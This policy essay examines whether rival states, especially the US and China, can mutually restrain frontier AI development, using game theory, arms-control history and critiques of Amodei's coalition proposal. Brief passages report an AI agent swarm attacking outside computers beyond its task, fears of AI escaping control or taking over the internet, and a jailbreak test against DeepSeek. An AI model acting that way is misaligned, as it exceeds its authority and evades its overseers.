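# Democracies, Autocracies and Restraint in Developing Very Powerful AI: The Strategic Argument and the Historical Cases

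## What restraint between rival states requires

Restraint in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) is a state's choice not to build something it could build, or to build it more slowly. Restraint is mutual when two or more rivals hold back, each on condition that the others do too. States have done this with other dangerous technologies, such as warships and nuclear missiles, and by 2026 some heads of AI companies and policy researchers wanted them to do the same with very powerful AI. In one version of the idea, democracies keep the lead, design the oversight, and ask or press other states to hold back. Whether that could work depends partly on what any two rivals, whatever their form of government, need before either will slow down.

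The main reason for slowing down is safety. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that developers need time to learn to control one generation of AI before they build the next, or people may lose control altogether. The main concerns are superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, and recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then does the same.

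### Who can build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Building them takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. In a database of notable models that Dror Poleg charted in August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

The United States is ahead of China in AI, though the size of its lead depends on how it is measured. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one scale. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In 2026, a US government testing centre put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI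 race*. That July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

The most recent figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached a given model's score. By that method Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, up from 64 when its weights were released a month earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that the gap may widen to as much as nine months, because the US government has tightened the rules on renting chips abroad and American companies are making it harder to train other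 models on their models' outputs.

Raw test scores are a poor guide to how far Chinese models trail American ones. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models only 3 per cent behind on one benchmark, with 81.1 points against 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. On a different index, the two countries' leading models scored 65 and 47 in late November. For a government considering a slowdown, time is a more useful measure, and a fair reading of the 2026 estimates puts the gap at three to eight months. Those estimates exclude anything companies have built but not released.

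The gap in compute is much wider. About 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the American advantage in training compute at roughly 16 to 1 but finds Chinese models only six and a half months behind, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, from the Russian technology site ServerNews. The institute attributes this partly to Chinese companies learning from the outputs of stronger models. Outsiders are also unsure how many chips China has. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, and this uncertainty would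 make it harder to check whether China was keeping to a limit.

### Forms of restraint

States could hold back in several ways. They could ban particular uses, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, without restricting development. They could agree to report incidents, so that if one government's AI system accidentally breaks into a foreign network, that government tells the other side before the other side mistakes the accident for an attack. Pacing goes further and slows the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A training cap limits the compute that a developer may use to train one model. A pause halts the development of more capable AI for a set time or until the parties have met some condition.

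In practice, these measures differ in how much a state loses if it complies and its rival does not. A government that reports its accidents while its rival hides its own loses some prestige and perhaps a secret, but one that pauses alone may lose its lead. A ban on uses places little burden on a developer, but a breach may come to light only when somebody uses the forbidden system. A fixed cap on compute restrains developers less each year, because they keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount.

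A state can also hold back by itself. Carlsmith describes "burning a lead", in which the leading country slows down and uses its advantage to do safety work until the others catch up. This would give the United States about three months by Raschka's estimate, and about eight by the US government's. A state could instead drop out of the race and accept falling behind, but whoever stayed in could still run the same risks. For restraint to last longer than the lead, rivals have to hold back together. Even then they must decide what research may continue, because a complete shutdown would also stop much of the safety work that the pause was meant to allow time for.

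### Two games

A simple model from game theory shows when joint restraint is stable. Two states must each choose to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, and the other faces the same payoffs.

| Own choice | Prisoner's dilemma: rival pauses | Prisoner's dilemma: rival races | Stag hunt: rival pauses | Stag hunt: rival races |
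|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing if its rival pauses, and 2 by racing and 1 by pausing if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. A state's beliefs about its rival don't change this result. If *p* is the probability that the rival pauses, the expected payoff is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, for pausing and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, for racing. Racing is better by 1 for any value of *p*, so a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would pause.

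The stag hunt is named for two hunters who can bring down a stag together but only a hare alone. In this game, fear of losing control of AI means that a joint pause is now worth 4 and winning the race alone only 3. If *p* is the probability that the other state pauses, pausing is worth 1 + 3*p* and racing 2 + *p*, so a state does better to pause whenever *p* is above one half. Joint pausing and joint racing are both stable. Which one happens depends on what each side expects, so a public promise or a record of kept agreements can change the result. The worse it is to be left behind, the more confident each side must be. If pausing alone were worth 0 instead of 1, each would need to be more than two-thirds sure that the other would pause.

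Carlsmith thinks many people are too quick to assume that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, and illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. The risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if a country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the country values extinction at 0 and a surviving world that it leads at 1, rushing alone is worth 0.5. Going slowly together is worth 0.9 times the value it places on a surviving world in which it shares influence with its rival. If that value is above about 0.56, the country should go slowly as long as its rival does. If it is lower, the country has an incentive to rush alone, and the situation is again a prisoner's dilemma.

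Whether a government rushes therefore depends on its views of the danger and of its rival. A government that puts the risk at 2 per cent if it rushes and 1 per cent if it goes slowly will rush unless it hardly cares who leads. Carlsmith concedes that an actor that does not believe in the danger may race whatever others do, and may not even want everyone to slow down.

Beliefs about the rival can also be wrong or resist evidence. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that the sense of China "catching up" has persisted through a year of tests that showed it behind, because people keep adding other worries. One is China's larger electricity supply, which Qian says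 cannot make up for its lack of advanced chips.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a state can have reason to keep the bargain if its rival is likely enough to detect cheating. Suppose a state that races in secret gets 4 if it goes undetected, but only 2 if its rival finds out early enough to join the race. If the rival finds out with probability *d*, the cheat's expected payoff is 4 − 2*d*. When *d* is above one half, that is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the bargain. For a real pause to last, keeping the bargain would have to remain the better choice month after month, which is the subject of formal models of an AI pause.

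### The commitment problem

A bargain that suits both sides today may not suit them next year. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, studies this as a cause of war. War destroys things of value, so some peaceful division should always leave both sides better off than fighting. One common explanation of why states fight anyway is that they misjudge each other's strength or resolve. Powell focuses on a different explanation, which is that states may have reason to break their agreements and no higher authority exists to enforce them.

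Some invented figures show how this leads to war. Two states share a territory worth 1 a year. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value, so fighting is worth 0.4 a year to each. An equal split would give each 0.5. Suppose, however, that one state will have a 90 per cent chance of winning from next year on. It will then be able to demand 0.72 a year and leave its neighbour 0.28. It can promise today not to do so, but its neighbour has no reason to believe the promise and would rather fight now for 0.4. If the neighbour looks more than six years ahead and counts each year equally, even an offer of the whole territory for the first year would not dissuade it.

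Large, rapid shifts in power undermine restraint between rival states. Powell finds this mechanism behind preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over things that affect future strength. If AI matters as much as its developers expect, an agreement on it would be a bargain over something that affects future strength. The danger is breakout, in which a state moves from compliance to a decisive lead, usually in secret at first. More information about a rival does not always make restraint easier. During the 1930s, Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it grew surer of his aims.

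### Inspection and its price

If each side could monitor the other closely enough, it would detect a breach at once and would not have to rely on promises. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to such monitoring because of a transparency–security trade-off, in which inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose a state to attack or espionage.

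Their model has one state that could arm and another that monitors it. In each round the monitoring state either offers a settlement or takes costly action, which might be war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The other state decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to arm in secret. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, it will keep a deal if

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

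Here *λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one round, and *τ* is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides jointly save by avoiding conflict or an arms race, *G* is what a successful cheat gains compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat stands to lose, weighted by the chance of being exposed either by monitors or by the attempt's success, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

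With *S* = 10, *G* = 60, *k* = 1 and *λ* = 0.1, monitors must catch at least 44 per cent of attempts. If *λ* rises to 0.15, so that a secret programme succeeds somewhat faster, they must catch about 76 per cent. If any access good enough to catch more than 60 per cent would reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit it than keep the deal, the two sides could still agree to restrain the slower technology but not the faster one. Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off between detection and exposure, the two sides could always find a deal, however great the temptation, because the suspected state could allow more access. Their online appendix extends the main results to rivals that can both arm.

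They test the theory in three settings. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count, so no inspectors were needed. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspection, because civilian factories and reservists could quickly be turned to war. Britain refused inspection, partly for fear of revealing how low its stocks had run, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the office that both concealed the programmes and protected his life. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. During the Cold War, most US–Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside the other's territory.

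These three arms races make up about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the theory has broad scope. The evidence for it is weaker than that figure suggests, because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for their variety and judge the severity of the trade-off largely from what officials believed or said at the time. A government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons has a strong motive to cite security instead. Their claim that the 2003 Iraq war would not have happened without the trade-off is plausible but impossible to check.

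The model implies that AI software is among the hardest things to limit, because it is small, quick to produce and similar to civilian goods. Coe and Vaynman contrast cyber weapons with warships on these grounds, and data centres are more like the warships. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, for example, estimates that site's capacity at 81,000 H100 equivalents, partly from satellite images and without anyone entering it. Methods of checking AI limits try to use this difference between software and data centres.

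### Democracies and autocracies

Inspection also threatens some states more than others. Coe and Vaynman compare a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the inspected sites, with one where the government controls the news and the army owns the sites. Inspectors in the closed country may see military weakness, corruption or dissent that its rulers hide from foreigners and from their own people, so the same visit is riskier for those rulers. This contrast is similar to the one between democracy and autocracy but not identical, because political scientists usually define those by how rulers gain power and what limits them once they have it.

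The Polity project, a long-running American dataset, scores countries from −10 to +10 by how they choose their executive, how far other institutions constrain it and how open political competition is. It counts scores of 6 and above as democracies and −6 and below as autocracies, with a mixed group in between. China has scored −7 for decades. The United States, usually near the top, fell to 5 at the end of 2020, just below the threshold for a democracy. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, asks thousands of country experts about matters such as the fairness of elections and freedom of expression, and sorts states into four groups. Closed autocracies do not let voters choose the chief executive in contested elections. Electoral autocracies hold such elections, but unfairly. Electoral democracies hold reasonably fair ones, and liberal democracies also have courts and legislatures that can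 restrain the government.

Democracies and autocracies both vary widely. An autocrat who answers to a party committee can lose office over a bad deal with a rival state, while one who has purged the committee runs less risk of this. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, but a British prime minister needs no such vote. The type of government also does not determine how open a country's AI work is. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, China's best-scoring model in late 2026, while the American models that score higher are closed.

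## The proposal that democracies lead and others hold back

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that democracies form a coalition to build very powerful AI under common rules. Members would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Other states could join once they met the coalition's standards.

Similar ideas go back a few years. In 2024 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", in which the United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and use their hold on the chip supply to stop others from undercutting them. Amodei (2025), writing in the Wall Street Journal in January, called for strong export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods or knowledge abroad. The same month, the Biden administration drew up a rule that sorted countries into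 tiers by how freely they could buy AI chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommended keeping some form of tiers and using chips as leverage.

### The argument for a coalition

Amodei expects AI to become the main source of any country's military and economic power. If a country's data centres held the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, its government could assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to making drones and 10 million to intelligence work. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

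AI could also make autocracy harder to end. Rulers who want to watch and suppress a population have always needed many people to do it, and those people can refuse. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* argues that AI could do this work instead. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data on a large scale.

Anthropic also thinks a large lead would make safety work easier. If Chinese companies are close behind, American ones feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead, because the lead gives Washington leverage.

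Amodei proposes a coalition based on these premises. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines, test models to compatible standards, make their rules for approving medicines more similar, and defend one another with AI-powered drones and cyber defences. Each would keep authority over its own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. If it doesn't, the coalition would still leave democracies well placed to contain and outcompete the regimes that stay outside.

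The ban on repression makes the offer much less attractive to some states than to others. A small autocracy might change its surveillance laws in return for chips, but China's rulers would have to give up methods they use to stay in power. Unless the two sides also negotiated separately, the coalition would in practice deny China the chips.

### Chips as the main tool

Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor that governments can control. Anthropic's *2028* cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, and an estimate that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

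The Huawei figures overstate the practical gap, because Chinese companies also use American chips, some of them smuggled. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance also rent American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which was legal when Anthropic wrote, because the law covered chip sales but not remote use. Chinese companies also practise distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic thinks that if the United States and its allies close these routes, they may lead by 12 to 24 months in 2028. In its other scenario, they fail to close them, Chinese models stay only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese AI spreads through poorer countries.

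American policy has been less consistent than either scenario. The government still bars the sale of the most advanced chips to China, but in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its less advanced H200 there. By the following May, officials had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, but no chips had shipped, and Beijing told companies to pause their orders. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that the administration has also held back from sanctioning Chinese companies that distil American models. China could retaliate by restricting the rare earths used in missiles and drones. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* judged that Washington would probably settle somewhere between bargaining over the controls and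 enforcing them strictly.

### Pacing within the lead

By September, Amodei also wanted the leading companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because companies were using it to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside computers unrelated to its task. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

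The plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

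For the third step, Amodei describes four rising levels of agreement with China, according to Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The second is testing powerful models before release, both for dangerous abilities and for alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on Cold War missile limits. The highest is a full pause, which Amodei considers unlikely because compliance would be hard to verify, The Indian Express reports.

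Until China agrees to slow down, Amodei would let American companies slow only as far as their lead allows. Any slowdown, in his words, should be "limited by the lead" (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). Meanwhile, he would widen that lead over three to five years through chip controls and action against smuggling, model theft and distillation. He expects this to give both sides more room to negotiate limits later.

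Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, but the lead in late 2026 was only about three to eight months. A slowdown of a year or two would need something like the lead in Anthropic's better scenario for 2028. Without an early agreement with China, most of the slowdown would depend on widening the lead first. That would take years, and the swarm that Amodei fears could arrive within a year.

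Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, takes the same position on authoritarian states. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wants the United States to pursue safety agreements with China without loosening export controls. Most of the essay is about American law. Amodei asks Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called that delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Raschka estimates the lead at 93 days, so a 90-day wait would use up almost all of it if progress slipped by the full 90 days.

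### What a lead is worth

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. One country might have the best model while the other puts AI into more factories, vehicles and schools. AI-driven drones need minerals, factories and trained engineers as well as software. Bauschard argues that the lead that matters is a specific difference in capability, such as being able to launch a cyberattack that the other side cannot detect or recover from.

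Anthropic accepts part of this. In *2028* it treats domestic adoption and global sales as separate fronts, on which China could win even with slightly weaker models. It still puts model capability first, because a government can use some new capabilities, such as finding software flaws, within weeks, and because a country with more compute can run more experiments, find better methods and extend its lead.

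If leads grow in this way, a few months could become the three years in Amodei's comparison with the marines, but if they don't, the follower may catch up before the leader has built much with its advantage. Epoch AI's record of the gap since 2023 shows little sign so far that the lead is compounding. Anthropic would reply that smuggling and distillation have kept the gap small, and that AI has only recently begun to speed up AI research. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, while the Anthropic paper expects it by 2028. This delay of a year or two is a reason to doubt that the next two years must be decisive, though it does not refute the forecast.

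Amodei acknowledges that the premise about repression applies to democracies too. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wrote in an earlier essay that AI-powered mass surveillance and propaganda against a government's own people are entirely illegitimate, but defended using the same tools against autocracies. In June he also proposed a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. These safeguards depend on lawmakers passing them. The coalition would also need to decide which countries count as democracies. If it had used Polity's threshold at the end of 2020, it would have excluded the United States.

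### Whether racing defeats its own aim

In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper from the winter of 2024–25, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, a rival that is losing has reason to attack before the race ends. A system strong enough to defeat a great power might also be strong enough to escape its makers' control. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own democracy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that unsafe AI is quicker and easier to build than safe AI, so racing rewards those who neglect safety and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on it.

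The danger of attack is an example of Powell's commitment problem, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. Bauschard warns that if the United States gained an overwhelming lead, Chinese leaders might think they were running out of time to act, and might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort.

Supporters of the lead can answer that chip controls slow China without making anyone else hurry. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* defends the controls as a safety measure in reply to Qian, who argues that describing them that way harms the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere. The argument that nobody else has to hurry is a fair reply to the charge of cutting corners, but it doesn't address the closing window, because China still falls behind.

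The case for an American lead also assumes that American companies are more careful. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Shultz replies that OpenAI's own disclosures of misbehaving models contradict the claim that American companies are carefully preventing such risks. The DeepSeek test is good evidence about misuse but much weaker evidence about loss of control. The incidents that alarmed Amodei happened at American companies.

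### Rules that others did not write

The Toda Peace Institute, a research body in Tokyo, published a critique that accepts Amodei's view of the danger but not the idea that a coalition of democracies can govern it. The critique argues that global risks require global rules. It recommends a process in the UN General Assembly on how to verify limits, with a central role in setting standards for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks. A body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition would have the power to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them.

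This would give outsiders a say but take time, and Amodei could reply that a coalition can start with the states that already agree. The coalition's weakness is that it asks some states to follow rules they had no part in writing. Sinha considers India to be in third place, and observes that for a country in that position, every measure to slow China slows everyone else too.

Autocracies may also doubt that the coalition would leave them alone, and a government that expects to be undermined has little reason to give up a source of power. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports the views of people who ran role-playing games about the future of AI. They came to see agreements that guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to a good outcome. Impressions from games are weak evidence about real governments, but guaranteeing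 autonomy is a real difficulty for Amodei, who has also argued that democracies should use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

Even without such plans, hostile language may make agreement harder. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against common threats. Falcucci concedes that the study did not cover political leaders and suggests that both countries talk about what they stand to lose.

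### The company's interest

Anthropic would gain commercially from parts of this plan. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that a slowdown limited to American companies would put them at a disadvantage, while one that also bound China would preserve their lead. Cheap Chinese models were already taking customers from American companies. On OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to models from many companies, the American share of use fell from about 70 to about 30 per cent in a year. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

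Technology companies have long invoked China in their own interest. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Anthropic is unusual in invoking China while asking for regulation of its own industry, but its critics see self-interest in that too. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses it of exaggerating risks to win rules that would hurt open models, and the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam argues that rules only rich companies can afford would keep competitors out.

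Amodei replies that Anthropic is the only frontier company to restrict sales of its services to companies under Chinese control, a policy it adopted in September 2025. The policy costs Anthropic revenue, though it may also protect its models from distillation. The measures are better judged one by one. A crackdown on distillation would help Anthropic's business whether or not it made anybody safer, so the claim that it improves safety needs independent evidence. Outside evaluators and a delay in training are costly for the company, so commercial interest explains them less well.

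### Asking for restraint while pulling ahead

A model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) helps show whether a wider lead would make China hold back. If the winner of the race keeps control of its AI, it gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. Losing control carries a penalty of *C*. The winner always keeps control if it held back, but only with probability 0.85 if it raced.

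Suppose the leader holds back, and the follower has a 10 per cent chance of winning if it does the same and a 60 per cent chance if it races. (These odds are invented.) If the winner takes everything, so that *W* = 1, holding back is worth 0.1 to the follower and racing is worth

0.6 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

The follower therefore races unless *C* is above about 4.6, meaning that it thinks losing control is more than 4.6 times as bad as winning is good. If chip controls halve both of its chances, to 5 and 30 per cent, the threshold is still 4.6, because the value of racing and the value of holding back have both halved. If the winner's advantage shrinks to 0.3, however, the threshold falls to about 0.7. The follower would also stop if the lead were so large that racing became hopeless, but a moderately wider lead might change nothing.

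Sinha similarly concludes from the model that the follower stops racing when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it has fewer chips. Chip controls may even reduce that fear. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies think runaway self-improvement is still far off, partly because they have so little compute, and that policymakers seem to agree. They therefore see little reason to slow down.

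Export controls could still work as a bargaining tool. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle it to get an agreement that binds both sides. The threat works only if China can avoid the penalty by agreeing. Amodei would keep the export controls in place during the talks. That gives China little reason to accept a limit on the pace of AI development, especially if it expects its faster-growing electricity supply to help it catch up.

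The United States can therefore widen its lead and still get China to accept some restraint, as long as that restraint does not affect the lead. A ban on AI-made biological weapons and an exchange of warnings about accidents both meet this condition. At a September 2026 summit where chip controls were not on the agenda, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?*. A limit on the speed of AI development would affect the lead directly, and China would probably want looser chip controls in return.

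## Whether the type of government affects restraint

Amodei's plan treats democracies as more dependable partners than autocracies. This assumption is common, but little research supports it. Schmid observes in *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation* that nobody has systematically investigated whether autocracies comply with international rules less often than democracies do. Political scientists have proposed several ways in which the type of government could matter, but most of them can favor either democracies or autocracies.

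### Audience costs

A leader who breaks a public commitment may suffer political damage at home, which political scientists call audience costs. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The longer the public confrontation lasts, the more political damage a leader suffers by backing down. A leader who is bluffing therefore has reason to back down early, so one who holds out shows the other side that the threat is real. Fearon expected democracies to be better at sending such signals, because elected leaders can't control how voters will punish them.

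The same reasoning could apply to promises. If a president would lose office for secretly breaking a treaty, the other side has more reason to trust the president to keep it.

Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, replies that most autocrats answer to somebody too. Three things matter: whether the people around a leader can act together against him, whether they think worse of a leader who backs down, and whether foreigners can see that they might act. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 after securing the support of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, and nearly all of them kept their posts. In a personalist regime, one ruler controls the security services and hands out the top jobs, so officials risk their lives if they plot and may lose their positions even if they succeed.

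Leaders try not to make threats that they would have to withdraw, so Weeks could not just count how often they were punished for withdrawing them. Instead, Weeks looked at 1,582 military disputes from 1946 to 1999 and asked whether the target of a threat or attack responded with military action. Targets should resist less often when they believe a threat. When Weeks grouped all autocracies together, democracies met less resistance, as Fearon's argument predicts. That result changed once Weeks separated the autocracies by type and allowed for military power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute.

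| Government making the threat | Estimated chance that the target resists |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party regime | about 27% |
| Monarchy in which the royal family shares power | about 27% |
| Military regime | 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

These estimates have wide margins of error. Only personalist regimes and autocracies that had recently changed their political system differed clearly from stable democracies.

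Critics of the whole theory argue that leaders rarely make threats so clear that they cannot back down, and that voters care more about a policy than about whether it matches what the leader said. Voters may also react differently to broken promises than to broken threats, since people who despise a leader for giving way to a rival may cheer when the same leader abandons a treaty with that rival.

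If Weeks is right, a promise from China's leaders could be as believable as one from an American president, provided China still counts as a single-party regime. It did in 1999, but China has since abolished the limit on presidential terms and Xi Jinping has purged many senior generals, which moves the country towards the personalist type.

### Openness and whistleblowers

A government in an open country can hide a breach of an agreement only if many people who are free to talk stay silent. A scientist can go to a newspaper, a legislator can demand documents, and a court can protect them both. This openness provides informal verification, because a rival may learn of a breach from the press. The Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons programme for years after it signed the treaty banning such weapons. Hiding it would have been harder in a country with a free press.

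Democracies have also kept weapons programs secret and punished people who revealed them. In 1929, the magazine *Die Weltbühne* reported that Weimar Germany was building up military aviation in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. A German court sentenced the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to 18 months in prison. In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave a British newspaper details of Israel's nuclear weapons, which the country had probably had for nearly two decades. He spent 18 years in prison.

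Openness also helps closed states more than open ones, because a closed state can watch an open one with little effort, while the open state has to ask for inspections.

Exposing violations may even weaken an agreement. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) argues that publicising violations often undermines international rules, because it shows governments how common cheating is and makes each violation seem more threatening. *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) supports part of this with evidence from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Members were more likely to comply after long periods with few violations, and more likely to cheat when they saw others cheating. Governments that expect leaks therefore need a plan for responding to small violations, or news of one could make the agreement collapse.

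### Legislatures that must approve a treaty

In principle, the Senate's two-thirds requirement makes an American treaty a more solid promise, because the treaty then has support beyond one president. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, show that the requirement also gives presidents who favour arms control a particular problem. In their model, each politician values a level of military spending at

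(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

Here *m* is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, *f* is the rival's share, and *g* is how much the politician cares about strength relative to the rival. The first part is what remains for everything else, and the second is the country's share of whatever the two sides are competing for.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both countries spend 0.25 and a treaty would cut both to 0.15. The model assumes that presidents know whether the rival will comply. A moderate president with *g* = 1 gets 1.25 without the treaty, 1.35 if both sides keep it, and about 1.23 if the rival secretly stays at 0.25. This president would refuse to sign if the rival were going to cheat, so the signature reassures the Senate. A dovish president with *g* = 0.64 gets 1.07 without the treaty and 1.09 even if the rival cheats. That president would sign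 either way, so senators learn nothing about the rival from the signature.

A dovish president can overcome Senate opposition to an arms treaty by winning over a senator who knows the subject and is known to be tough on defence. Such senators ask for something in return, usually more military spending in areas that the treaty doesn't cover. Richard Nixon, a Republican hawk, made few concessions to get the first US–Soviet limits on missiles through the Senate in 1972, by 88 votes to 2. In 1979 Senator Sam Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year in return for supporting Jimmy Carter's follow-up treaty, SALT II. Carter had asked for 3 per cent and moved to about 4, but withdrew the treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Barack Obama won approval for the New START treaty in 2010, by 71 votes to 26, after promising $85 billion over ten years to modernise the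 nuclear arsenal.

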